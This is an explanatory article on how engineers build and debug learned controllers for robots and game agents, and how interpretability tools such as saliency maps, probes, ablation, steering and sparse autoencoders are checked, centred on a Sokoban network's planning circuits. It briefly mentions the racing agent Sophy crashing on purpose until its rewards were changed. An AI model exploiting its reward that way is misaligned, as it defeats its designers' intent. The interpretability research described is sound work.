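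Agility describes the network as an "always on" safety layer, but its post includes no results from tests before release. Some outside evidence comes from *Learn to Teach* (Wu, Nal and colleagues, 2025), for which a Georgia Tech lab trained its own controller for Digit. Using this controller, the robot crossed gravel, grass and slopes, and kept its balance when the researchers pushed and pulled it. It also crossed a slippery floor that gave trouble to another controller, which the paper's page identifies as Agility's own. The comparison shows that a university lab could improve on the company's controller in at least one situation. It is not a reliable test of networks against hand-written control, because the lab does not explain how Agility's controller worked and was judging its own method.

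Figure has given networks an even larger share of the work. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* presents a system with three layers that controls a humanoid robot:

- System 2 interprets the scene and an instruction such as "carry the bowls to the counter", and passes a goal to System 1.
- System 1 takes in images from cameras in the head and palms, readings from touch sensors in the fingertips, and the positions of the joints. It outputs target positions for every joint 200 times a second.
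- System 0 takes in the state of the joints and the motion of the body, and sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second. It has 10 million weights, and its job is to follow System 1's targets without falling over.

System 0 learned in simulation to copy more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement. Figure did not have to write separate rewards for walking, turning and crouching. The robots practised in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once, with varied physics.

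According to Figure, System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ code. The company doesn't explain what it counted, and a total like this can change a great deal depending on whether it includes comments, blank lines, tests and code that the robot no longer used. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* repeats the number as the company's claim. Without the code or a breakdown, nobody outside Figure can confirm it. The number also doesn't show how much ordinary code is left in the robot, which still needs software to read its cameras and run its motors.

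If the count is right, the old code would fill about 2,200 pages at 50 lines to a page, and probably no single engineer understood all of it. But an engineer could search it, stop it at a chosen line and ask a colleague why that line was there. By the same count, System 0 has about 91 weights for every line it replaced, and no engineer picked any of them for a reason.

In Figure's public demonstration of Helix 02, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher for four minutes, performing 61 actions without human help. It closed a drawer with its hip when its hands were full. The Decoder points out that Figure gave no error rate and did not say how many attempts the footage took. The dishes were plastic, and it is unclear how the robot would manage in a kitchen with a different layout.

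### Ace: a habit that nobody chose

Sony's table-tennis robot, Ace, is a research machine, and its makers have been unusually open about its faults. Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* describes how nine ordinary cameras and three event-based sensors, which register only changes in brightness, together track the ball and measure its spin. For each shot, one part of the system selects a skill, and a learned controller carries it out with an eight-jointed arm. The controller updates its commands 1,000 times a second, so Ace can change its swing while the ball is in the air.

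The controller trained in simulation alongside a "critic", a second network that estimated how well the controller was doing. The critic had perfect information about the simulated game, while the controller had only realistic sensor readings. The controller learned to combine those readings and anticipate the ball's path without anyone specifying how. Peter Dürr, the lead engineer, had seen the method work in the racing game Gran Turismo but doubted it would work on a physical robot. "I didn't think this was possible at all", he recalls in Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026). He knew exactly what information each network received, but was still surprised by what the controller learned to do with it.

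Ace also picked up a habit its engineers would like to remove. It tends to hit the ball sooner after the bounce than human players do, even when it would do better to move back from the table. Dürr says that this habit "just emerged" from training and may limit the variety of Ace's shots. He expects Ace to learn more human-like timing as it explores more options in training. He can predict this without knowing which part of the network controls the timing.

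The evidence for Ace's skill is better than for most robots because table tennis has rules and referees. In April 2025, licensed umpires from the Japan Table Tennis Association officiated its matches against five elite players and two professionals. Ace won several matches against the elite players but did not beat the professionals, and *Nature* published the results. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports a first win against a professional in December 2025 and wins against seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026. These later results come from Sony's own account.

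Safety required other checks. People who played against early versions of Ace wore helmets, pads and glasses. Sony let them take off some of this gear only after it had validated the robot further and obtained safety certification.

For all five robots, the makers can state the task they set the network, but they had to watch the robot to find out how the network would do it.

| Controller | What engineers chose | What training decided |
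|---|---|---|
| Spot | Stairs, floors and friction to practise on; reward terms; the job left to MPC | How to respond to a particular slip |
| ANYmal | Simulated terrain, posture goals and hardware limits | The pattern of its steps |
| Digit | Hand and torso targets across its whole reach; a reward for reaching them | When to step and how to shift its weight |
| Helix 02 (System 0) | Human movements to copy; 1,000 commands a second | How hard each joint pushes to keep the balance |
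| Ace | Sensors, simulated ball physics and the design of the arm | How soon to hit the ball after it bounces |

### Finding the cause of a fall

Suppose Spot slips on a staircase while running its old controller. An engineer can use the log to compare what the controller predicted with what happened. If it predicted that the foot would grip and the foot slid, the friction in the model was wrong. If one of the other plans would have been safer, the scoring was wrong. Either way, the engineer can identify the equation or rule that caused the slip. Fixing it is harder, because it also affects how Spot walks everywhere else.

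When a robot with a learned controller falls, engineers usually start by trying to reproduce the fall. Boston Dynamics recreates falls in simulation, adds them either to the network's training or to the tests that later versions have to pass, and then retrains the network. As in the repairs to Supreme Commander 2 and Sophy, the engineers don't need to find the weights responsible. This method works well for faults they have already seen, provided the simulator can reproduce them.

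As the table tennis robot Ace met stronger opponents and faster smashes, some of its returns flew off the end of the table, although the same shots landed safely in simulation. The engineers compared the ball's predicted path with its measured path and found that their simulator overestimated the air resistance on very fast balls, which made simulated balls come down too early. More training in that simulator would not have fixed the problem.

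A system with several parts gives engineers more places to make such comparisons. In Helix 02, System 1 sends target joint positions to System 0, so an engineer can check whether a fall began with a bad target or with System 0 failing to follow a good one. The goal that System 2 sends to System 1 is harder to check because it is a set of activations, not a sentence or a list of positions. If the robot puts a bowl in the wrong cupboard, engineers may not be able to tell from the log whether System 2 chose the wrong cupboard or System 1 misread the goal. A state machine like the one in Digit's grocery demonstration would record which stage the robot had reached.

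### Do engineers think they need an explanation?

Boston Dynamics treats large-scale testing as enough to release a learned walking controller. The company says in its post that it learned years ago that it needs testing "at a representative scale" to be confident in any change to its software. It tested the network through the same process as its earlier code, and the post mentions no requirement to explain the network's internal steps before release.

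This approach should work for ordinary falls. If Spot fell once every 500 hours, a fleet running 2,000 hours a week would see about four falls a week, so engineers could soon tell whether a new controller was better. But if a fault appeared only once in 100,000 hours, it would show up in the fleet about once a year, and Spot's customers might well find it first. Testing also can't cover a situation that nobody thought to include.

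In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) study large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They call the lack of insight into how such networks work "a central challenge" for using learned controllers in the real world. They contrast these networks with traditional robotics, where engineers work from explicit models of how the robot moves. They argue that the move to general-purpose robots makes the problem worse. A company can test a factory robot thoroughly on its one task, but a general-purpose robot has to behave well in places its makers have never seen, and they ask how anyone will find and fix the cause when it fails.

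Spot and ANYmal show that companies can sell robots with learned controllers without answering that question. But both robots use their networks for walking, where it is fairly clear what counts as a failure and a simulator can generate as many stairs and slippery floors as needed. Häon and colleagues have a stronger case for a robot like Figure's, because a household robot may meet unfamiliar objects, rooms and instructions in any combination, and its maker can test only a small share of those combinations.

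Other engineers also care about explanations, but of a different kind. In Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), Peter Wurman, who helped lead the work on that racing network, says that understanding why something works is at least as important as getting a good result. His colleague Peter Stone calls choosing the inputs, actions and rewards the "art" of reinforcement learning. Sony's team relied on this kind of understanding when it changed the rewards to stop Sophy crashing on purpose. The speaker in Humanoid's talk calls intuition from control theory "indispensable" for putting a network on a robot. That knowledge of how bodies, motors and feedback behave helps an engineer choose sensible outputs and limits before training starts.

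Robot makers with this kind of knowledge can still be surprised by how their machines perform. Wu thought it reasonable that his controller would walk on flat ground, but he and his colleagues were "kind of skeptical" that it would handle rough terrain outside the simulator. He said the simulated results had looked "not terrible, but not great". Although he had invented the training method, he had to take the robot outside to find out that the controller worked there.

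## Which tools look inside a network, and how are their answers checked?

The game studios and robot makers mostly fixed their controllers by changing the training and then testing again. Researchers studying the inside of a network mainly use five tools: saliency maps, probes, ablation, steering and sparse autoencoders. All five can produce convincing but wrong answers. Atari games are good for catching these errors because a researcher can rearrange the game and check whether an explanation still holds.

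### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a picture that marks the parts of an input that most affect a network's output. In early work on Atari players, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made these maps by blurring. Their method takes one frame of a game, blurs a small patch of it, and runs the network on both the original and the blurred frame. It then compares the scores the network gives to the possible actions:

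saliency of the patch = ½ × (sum of the squared changes in the action scores)

Suppose a network scores a game's two actions at 2.0 and 1.0, and blurring the ball changes the scores to 1.4 and 1.8. The changes are −0.6 and 0.8, so the ball's saliency, which is half the sum of the squared changes, is ½ × (0.36 + 0.64) = 0.5. Repeating this every five pixels across an 80-by-80 frame takes 256 blurred copies and gives a heat map of saliency.

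Other methods hide whole objects, or calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. None of these maps shows how the network uses the parts that are marked. If the ball is bright on the map, the network may be using the ball's height, its speed or just its presence on the screen.

Greydanus and his colleagues nevertheless inferred the networks' strategies from their maps. Their Pong network beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. As the network lined up this shot, the map marked the network's paddle and very little else, not even the ball. They concluded that the network had learned a precise series of moves that worked against this predictable opponent. In Space Invaders, the map marked an alien before the network shot it, which they interpreted as aiming.

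Greydanus and colleagues' best-known example comes from Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong players dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces above it and scores quickly. The researchers found that the site of the tunnel lit up over a single frame and stayed bright until the tunnel was finished. They described this as the network entering a "tunneling mode".

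They also tested the method on a problem with a known answer. At the top of each frame, they added pixels that gave away an expert player's next move, and they trained networks to copy the expert. Other networks received random pixels instead. The researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly showed which networks were relying on the hints. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that the team verified a map only in this case, where the team had planted the answer itself.

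### What happened when researchers changed the games

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims that researchers had based on saliency maps of game-playing networks. Only three of the claims came with any further experimental evidence. They then tested three claims of this kind on their own networks, using versions of Breakout and Amidar in which they could move objects and change the score.

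If a Breakout network has learned to aim at tunnels, the map should mark a tunnel wherever it appears. The researchers mirrored the wall so that the tunnel moved to the other side, and then mirrored the ball and paddle as well. The bright area did not carry over properly in either case, so its brightness depended on the tunnel's position. The test measured the map and not where the network sent the ball, so the network may still have been aiming at tunnels, but the original map was no longer good evidence of this.

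In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the maps often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player's own character, which suggested that the network was using the score to find its way. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. The network played worse, by an amount that depended on the alteration, but the score's brightness on the maps stayed much the same, so an observer could learn very little from it about how the network would play. The researchers also found no substantial link between an enemy's brightness and its distance from the player, although they had had the impression that enemies grew brighter as they came closer.

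They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but not for confirming them. They had not examined the same networks as Greydanus's team, so they did not disprove any particular claim about those networks, but they showed that a saliency map alone is not enough evidence to accept such a claim.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) later reported a clearer case from Pong. Their maps of Pong networks marked the ball and both paddles, which looked like a sensible way to play. But when the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible while it kept playing, the networks did no better than random players. The built-in opponent follows the ball closely (the correlation between their heights is above 0.99), so a network can do well by watching the opponent instead of the ball. In *Deep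 Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) argue that such maps mislead viewers and that only changing the game exposes the shortcut.

More recent work combines saliency maps with changes to the game. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up the saliency of each kind of object over 50 frames instead of interpreting single pictures. They compared Breakout networks trained by four methods. With two of the methods, about 60% of the saliency was on the bricks, and with the other two, about 20%. When the team changed the colour of the bricks, the networks with high brick saliency lost nearly their whole score at points during training, while the others played about as well as before. Changing the wall or the score display, which had little saliency,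 made no measurable difference to any of the networks.

This is much better evidence than a striking picture, because an experiment confirmed the weakness the maps suggested. But Beylier and colleagues write that their saliency totals alone cannot establish whether a network uses what they mark.

In the newest attempt to settle such questions, Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console in software that saliency methods can analyse. Their versions exactly match a standard emulator's memory contents and pixels on all 64 games they support. Since the researchers know how the console turns a joystick movement into a picture, they can check whether a map of that process is right. So far they have published only a qualitative demonstration. The console is also not a trained network, so a method that works on it could still fail on a network that plays the games.

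### Probes

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on network internals, gives the formula for a linear probe, which reads a chosen quantity from a network's activations:

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

Here h is the list of activations in one layer, and ŷ is the probe's estimate of the quantity. W and b are numbers set during training. The function g leaves the result unchanged if the probe estimates a quantity such as height, or converts the result into probabilities if the probe chooses between categories.

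To look for the ball's height in a Pong network, a researcher would run the network on many frames and record the activations and the true heights. Without changing the network, she would fit W and b to some of the frames and measure the probe's accuracy on the rest. High accuracy shows only that the activations contain the information, which could be left over from an earlier step.

A made-up Pong controller shows how to check whether a network uses what a probe can read. The controller has two hidden units, one for the height of the ball and one for the height of the opponent's paddle:

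h1 = max(0, ball height)

h2 = max(0, opponent's height)

Its output u is the height to which it moves its own paddle:

u = 0 × h1 + 1 × h2

The probe ŷ = h1 gives the exact height of the ball. A researcher can test whether the controller uses that information by changing h1 while the controller runs and watching the output.

| Situation | h1 | h2 | Probe's estimate of ball height | Paddle target u |
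|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | 40 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Researcher sets h1 to 90 | 90 | 41 | 90 | 41 |
| Researcher sets h2 to 90 | 40 | 90 | 40 | 90 |

Changing h1 moves the probe's estimate of the ball to near the top of the screen, but the paddle target stays at 41. Changing h2 moves the target immediately. The controller plays well only because the opponent follows the ball. In a real network, a weight would rarely be exactly zero, but the effects of several weights can cancel or be too small to change the action.

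*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports a similar mismatch in a real network, although that network counts objects in pictures and does not control anything. The network divides each picture into patches and has a set of activations for each patch. Huang and Chang used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the network into another. In one experiment, they ran the network on a picture of a square and a rectangle, then on the same picture without the rectangle. When they copied the square's middle-layer activations from the first run into the second, the network's answer changed from one to two, even though the square was in both pictures.

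Yet probes did poorly at reading the total count from those middle-layer activations. In the last layers, probes could read it from the object patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying those activations no longer changed the answer. Someone using only probes would therefore have picked the wrong layers as the ones that mattered. Huang and Chang suggest that by the last layers the network had already moved the count into a separate summary, which it uses to answer, but they call this explanation preliminary.

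Even when a network uses a quantity, a probe may read it differently than the network does. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tested ordinary linear probes that were accurate but failed intervention tests, in which the researchers changed the activations along the direction the probe had found. Penalizing large probe weights, and choosing the size of the penalty by how well these interventions worked, largely fixed the problem. This suggests that researchers should test a probe by intervention while building it, as well as afterwards.

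### Ablation

Ablation means switching off part of a network to see what changes. The researcher replaces the activations of a unit, a group of units or a whole layer with zero or with their average. She then runs the network again and records the change in its output or game score.

In the Pong controller, setting h1 to zero has no effect, and setting h2 to zero sends the paddle to the bottom of the screen. This shows that the controller needs h2, but not what h2 represents. The same problem arose with the Atari chip, where a transistor could be necessary only for Donkey Kong without performing a function specific to that game.

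Ablation can also miss parts that matter. Suppose the controller had a third unit identical to h2 and used whichever of the two was larger. Switching off either one would change nothing, but switching off both would make the controller fail. Conversely, a researcher may wrongly conclude that a missing part did something specific, when an activation of zero is just so unusual for the network that later layers produce nonsense.

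In a closed loop, it is hard to tell from the score alone what an ablation did, because a robot may fall several steps after the change that caused the fall. The cause is easier to find if researchers also record the immediate change in the action.

Researchers can guard against some of these mistakes by also switching off parts chosen at random. If this does just as much damage, the original result is weak evidence of what the chosen part does. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) made this comparison for large robot networks and interprets one set of its results as a sign that the network was sensitive to many different changes, not that the chosen parts handled particular events.

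### Steering

Steering means changing activations while a network runs in order to change its behaviour. A common method adds a fixed pattern v to the activations h, multiplied by a strength α:

new activations = h + αv

The pattern might be the difference between the average activations in two situations, such as moving left and moving right, or a direction found by a probe. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that researchers have used such probe directions to steer networks as well as to read them. In the Pong controller, adding 20 to h2 raises the paddle target by 20, but adding 20 to h1 has no effect, even though the probe found the ball's height in h1.

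A successful result is useful to a builder who wants to correct a controller without retraining it. It is weaker evidence about how the network normally works, because a strong enough intervention can force a behaviour that the network would usually produce in another way. For example, adding 20 directly to the paddle target would also move the paddle, but it would not show how the controller chooses its target.

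*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) lists three concerns about results like these: effectiveness, faithfulness and selectivity. A researcher should therefore check that the push changes the intended behaviour, does so in the way the network normally would, and leaves other behaviour alone. A push that makes a robot turn left but also drop what it is carrying fails the selectivity test.

### Sparse autoencoders

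Probing and most steering require a researcher to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead searches for patterns without being given specific ones. It is a second network that breaks the first network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. This is meant to help because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

The researcher records a large number of activations, h, and trains the autoencoder to compress each one into a short list of active features and then rebuild it:

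f = ReLU(Ah + a)

ĥ = Df + d

Here f contains the strengths of the features, and ĥ is the rebuilt version of h. Training sets A, a, D and d to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term is the squared error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty that discourages the autoencoder from using many features, and the researcher chooses its weight λ. (The patterns in D usually have a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the penalty just by making its features weaker and the patterns larger.)

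Suppose h = (3, 1), and the autoencoder has one feature for each of the two positions. Using both, with strengths of 3 and 1, rebuilds h perfectly and gives a loss of 4λ. Using only the first gives an error of 1 and a loss of 1 + 3λ. If λ is 0.5, the losses are 2 and 2.5, so using both features is better. If λ is 2, the losses are 8 and 7, so leaving out the second feature is better. The number of features that appear active therefore depends partly on λ, which the researcher chooses.

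The output is a set of unnamed features. Researchers usually name each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most, which involves the same kind of guesswork as interpreting a saliency map. A feature may also leave out something the network needs, or describe something the network doesn't use. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* cites evaluations in which these features did not consistently beat simple linear methods at reading information from activations.

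*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a probe and ablation. It ranked the autoencoder's features by how much they contributed to the probe, and separately by how sensitive the network's output was to them. Switching off features that ranked high on both lists changed the output far more often than switching off the same number of random features, or of features that mattered only to the probe. Many of the features that made the probe accurate therefore had little effect on the network's behaviour.

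### A standard for claims about mechanism

Researchers who claim to have found a mechanism in a network should be able to predict what happens when someone changes it, whether the network plays Sokoban, solves mazes or moves a robot. They should predict which behaviour will change, in what direction, and which behaviour will stay the same. The prediction should also hold on inputs they did not use to form the claim, and the effect should be larger than that of a random change of similar size.

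The claim about the made-up Pong controller is that it stores the opponent's height in h2 and moves its paddle to that height. If so, raising h2 by 20 should raise the target by 20, and changing h1 should do nothing. Hiding the opponent should send the paddle to the bottom of the screen, because h2 will be zero. All three predictions are correct.

The experiments on real Pong networks support a narrower claim, that the networks depended on seeing the opponent. The researchers tested this by hiding the opponent in the game, not by changing the activations directly. To explain the mechanism, they would also have to find where the network represents the opponent's position, change that representation, and correctly predict where the paddle goes.

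## How much of a game-playing network has been explained?

The network that comes closest to this standard plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. Researchers have identified the activations that store its planned moves and many of the weights that compute the plan. When they changed either, the network mostly behaved as they had predicted. But they still can't say when or why it leaves one box halfway to its target and starts on another. In other game-playing networks, researchers have usually explained much less, such as how the network keeps track of one kind of object.

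### Sokoban and the network that plays it

A Sokoban player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked squares called targets. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner is stuck, and one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets in a walled space of 8 by 8 squares.

The network has a design called DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It receives the level as a tiny picture and outputs a move: up, down, left or right. In between are three layers, each with 32 channels. A channel is a grid of activations with one activation for each square of the level. This makes the network unusually easy to study, because a researcher can lay a channel over the level and see which squares are active. (Many channels are shifted by a square or two, which researchers have to correct for.)

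The network updates its channels with kernels, which are small grids of weights, here 3 by 3. A kernel computes a square's new activation from the old activations of that square and its eight neighbours. The network applies the same kernel at every square, so a kernel that passes an activation one square to the right does so everywhere on the board. The network is recurrent, which means its activations carry over from one round of calculation to the next. It runs all three layers three times before each move, and researchers call each run a tick.

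In training, the network gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and lost 0.1 for every move. Nobody gave it a planning method or a program for predicting the result of a push.

One network that plays Sokoban behaves as if it plans. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) made the player stand still for the first six steps of each level while the network kept running, which raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points. The network also often makes the player walk in circles before it pushes anything. Circling loses points, but it gives the network more time to compute before a move it can't undo.

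### Finding the plan in the activations

More time could help a network for other reasons, so behaviour alone doesn't show that it plans. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside a DRC network that they had trained themselves. They guessed that it would store two facts about each square:

- the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, or "never"
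- the direction in which the player will next push a box off the square, or "never"

Both facts are about the future, so the researchers could fill in the right answers only after watching the whole game. They then trained probes to read the answers from one layer's 32 activations at a square. Each probe had only 160 weights, one for each pairing of an activation with one of the five answers, so it was unlikely to be solving the puzzle itself. Similar probes that read the original picture did far worse. Adding the activations of the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network seems to store information about each square's future at that square.

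When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs on the level as arrows, the arrows usually joined into routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew tick by tick, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the first route took a box down a short corridor, which would have stopped the player from getting behind the box to push it further. Over the next few ticks, the arrows shifted to a longer route that worked. The researchers also gave the network 15 extra ticks by making the player stand still for five steps, and over those ticks the arrows predicted the player's later actions more accurately.

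The researchers then tried to change the plan. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could be moved along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the network takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and its pattern for the direction that begins the long route to the start of that route. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

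| What the researchers redirected | Success, by layer | Success with random patterns of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The player | 90% to 99% | 28% to 34% |
| A box | 56% to 81% | 4% to 32% |

The random patterns did surprisingly well, and their results varied widely, so disturbing the network is sometimes enough to make the player take the longer route. But the probe's patterns did much better in every layer. This is good evidence that the network uses the plan the probes detect, at least in levels built to have two clear routes.

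Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) tested a similar probe on difficult levels that nobody had designed for the purpose. It predicted the movement of boxes up to 50 moves ahead with over 90% accuracy. Using the probe to steer the network changed the next move as intended about 49% of the time. When the researchers tried all the other directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. The network tended not to make pushes that would have ruined the level, which accounts for some of the failures.

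### How the network builds a plan

A probe shows that a plan exists but not how the network makes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked at all 96 channels one by one and found that many could be understood without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for instance, a strong activation on a square means that when a box is there, the player will push it right.

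| Kind of channel | Number | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one particular direction |
| Player movement | 10 | The same for the player |
| Combined path | 29 | Planned moves in two or more directions |
| Next move | 8 | The move the player is about to make |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the player |
| No label | 21 | Nothing the researchers could identify |

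The researchers call the 59 channels in the top three rows "path channels". Short-term channels hold moves for roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels hold later moves. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. It keeps the later push in a long-term channel until the earlier one is done, then moves it to a short-term channel.

Once the researchers knew which channels held the plan, they could read the kernels between them. These build a plan in roughly this way:

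1. Kernels that respond to the picture activate path channels next to the boxes, the player and the targets. This gives every route a first square.
2. Other kernels extend each route. In a "box right" channel, one kernel copies an activation a square to the right, to lengthen a route that starts at a box. Another copies it to the left, to lengthen a route backward from a target. Weaker kernels copy activations into the channels for other directions, which lets a route turn a corner. Because they are weaker, routes tend to run straight until something stops them.
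3. Walls and targets add negative values, which stop the route from growing through them.
4. The kernels that lengthen a route also pass negative values along it. A route that runs into a wall therefore weakens from its end towards its start, until another branch can take over.
5. If two directions are active on one square, each reduces the other. The stronger one wins. This happens only in the short-term channels, so it doesn't erase pushes that the network needs later.

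To turn this plan into a move, the network copies the box's route into the player channels, shifted by one square because the player has to stand behind the box. It then picks out the move at the player's current square and spreads it across a whole channel, where the last part of the network reads it.

### One plan on a small grid

A simplified example shows how a route can grow and a dead end disappear without a rule for spotting dead ends. Suppose a box has to reach a target somewhere in these nine squares, and the player can get to any side of the box.

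| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | box | floor | floor |
| **B** | floor | wall | floor |
| **C** | wall | wall | target |

The box can reach the target by going right twice and then down twice. It can also go down to B1, where it gets stuck. Each planned push has a value between −1 and 1. The pushes right from A1, down from A1, and down from B3 start at 1. The last of these would put the box on the target. In every round, a push's new value is its old value plus the values of the pushes just before and after it on the same route. A wall always counts as −2. Any result above 1 becomes 1, and any result below −1 becomes −1.

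| Round | Right from A1 | Right from A2 | Down from A3 | Down from B3 | Down from A1 | Down from B1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

In round 1, the good route grows forward from the box to A2 and backward from the target to A3, and the two halves meet. On the other route, the push down from B1 gets 0 + 1 − 2 = −1 because there is a wall below B1. This −1 then spreads back to the box, lowering the push down from A1 to 0 in round 2 and to −1 in round 3. The only good push left for the box is to the right.

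The real network uses several channels for each direction, and its values and weights are not whole numbers. It must also handle levels where both routes work. If the walls at C1 and C2 were floor, the box could also go down twice and then right twice, and nothing would weaken that route. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level like this. Both routes first appeared with similar strength, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had shut off the other. When the researchers set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

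### How well the explanation held up

The researchers tested the labels by wiping what a group of channels remembered from the previous step. Wiping the 59 path channels cut the number of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Because the path group was larger, they also wiped 37 path channels chosen at random, which still cut the number of levels solved by 41.3%.

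The researchers also edited the channels to change the player's next move. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, slightly better than the 82.5% for the older probe. Both figures count a success if the edit worked for any alternative direction. The gain was larger for the channels that represent the player's own movements, where edits worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probe. Editing the last of the next-move channels worked 99.7% of the time, but those channels feed almost directly into the output, so this result is weak evidence about planning.

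To test the account of dead ends, the researchers took a level in which a route ran into a wall and turned back, and changed the negative values at the wall to positive ones. The network then planned to push the box straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, this kind of change stopped a route from weakening 85.1% of the time in the long-term channels, but only 48.9% of the time in the short-term ones. The researchers suggest that the short-term figure is lower because negative values in those channels also have other uses, such as in the competition between directions.

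The most persuasive test of the explanation checked a prediction that someone who had only watched the network play would have had no reason to make. The network normally takes short routes, as expected when every move loses points, but nothing in the mechanism measures a route's length. The network seems to choose short routes because they connect first. If so, it should choose a long route over a short one when the long one has a head start. The researchers started the network with two partly finished routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of joining up, and the network chose the longer one. When they left the long route three squares short, the network chose the short one.

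The explanation also helped the researchers fix a fault. In levels much larger than those used in training, the network's plans faded out after 10 to 15 squares. When the researchers multiplied the weights of one set of kernels by 1.2, the network solved a 40-by-40 level that it had previously failed. (The paper's main text gives the number as 1.4, but according to its appendix, the plan got stuck in a loop at 1.4.) For levels this large, the researchers also had to replace the last part of the network, which accepts only one board size.

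Whether all this counts as search depends partly on the definition. Bush and colleagues concluded that the network searches from both ends and evaluates its plans. The researchers in the 2024 study could find no score for each plan, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not compare several plans and pick the best. The later work found routes that exist at the same time and compete, and it treats a route's strength as a rough score, but that score leaves out length, which the reward penalizes. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal by reasoning internally. The experiments show that the network builds and discards routes before acting, but it is less clear that the word "goal" adds anything to that description.

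### What "partially" leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues say they have "partially" reverse-engineered the network, and list some behaviour they can't explain. The network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first. This saves walking, but they don't know how the network decides when to switch. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also make the network choose a different plan for no visible reason.

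The labels are also rough. The researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from the positions of the objects and the later moves of the player and boxes. On average, the predictions had a correlation of 66% with the real activations in the box channels, 48% in the combined path channels, and 40% in the unlabeled channels. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds because their method was simple, but it predicted the combined path channels only a little better than the unlabeled ones. The working notes on individual channels include tentative entries such as "some box-left-moves?".

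The account of the kernels describes averages. Many of the individual kernels that extend a downward route have the expected pattern, but most do not. The researchers say most of the exceptions are shifted versions of the pattern or have an extra square or two. Their simplified account also leaves out the cell state, a second store of memory in each layer. Replacing the cell state's contents with their average at the start of each step reduced performance by about 21%, so the network relies on it for some levels.

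About 0.8 million of the network's 1.29 million weights are in its last part, which turns the channels into a move. The researchers explain what information this part uses but not what each weight does. This gap may be minor, since a 135-weight replacement for it picked the same move 77.9% of the time. But the phrase "a network of 1.29 million weights" overstates how much they worked out in detail.

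A short formula can replace the balancing robot's whole network, but researchers have no such replacement for the Sokoban network. They can predict the effect of many changes, but they would still run the network to find out which box it will push first in a new level.

### Two earlier studies

The Sokoban work built on attempts to explain parts of other game networks. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, studied a network that plays CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and spinning saws to reach a coin. They identified the activations in one layer that raised or lowered the network's estimate of its chances of success. They grouped these activations by the objects they responded to, such as coins, which raised the estimate, and saws, which lowered it.

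This explained some of the network's mistakes. Its estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because it misidentified a yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin. In another case, the character landed on a saw that an enemy had hidden from view. The network has no memory, so it had no record of the saw once the enemy covered it.

To check that they had found the right activations, the researchers edited the weights so that later layers no longer received the signal for saws. They did the same for enemies moving left and ran each version on 10,000 levels.

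| Cause of failure | Original network | Blind to saws | Blind to enemies moving left |
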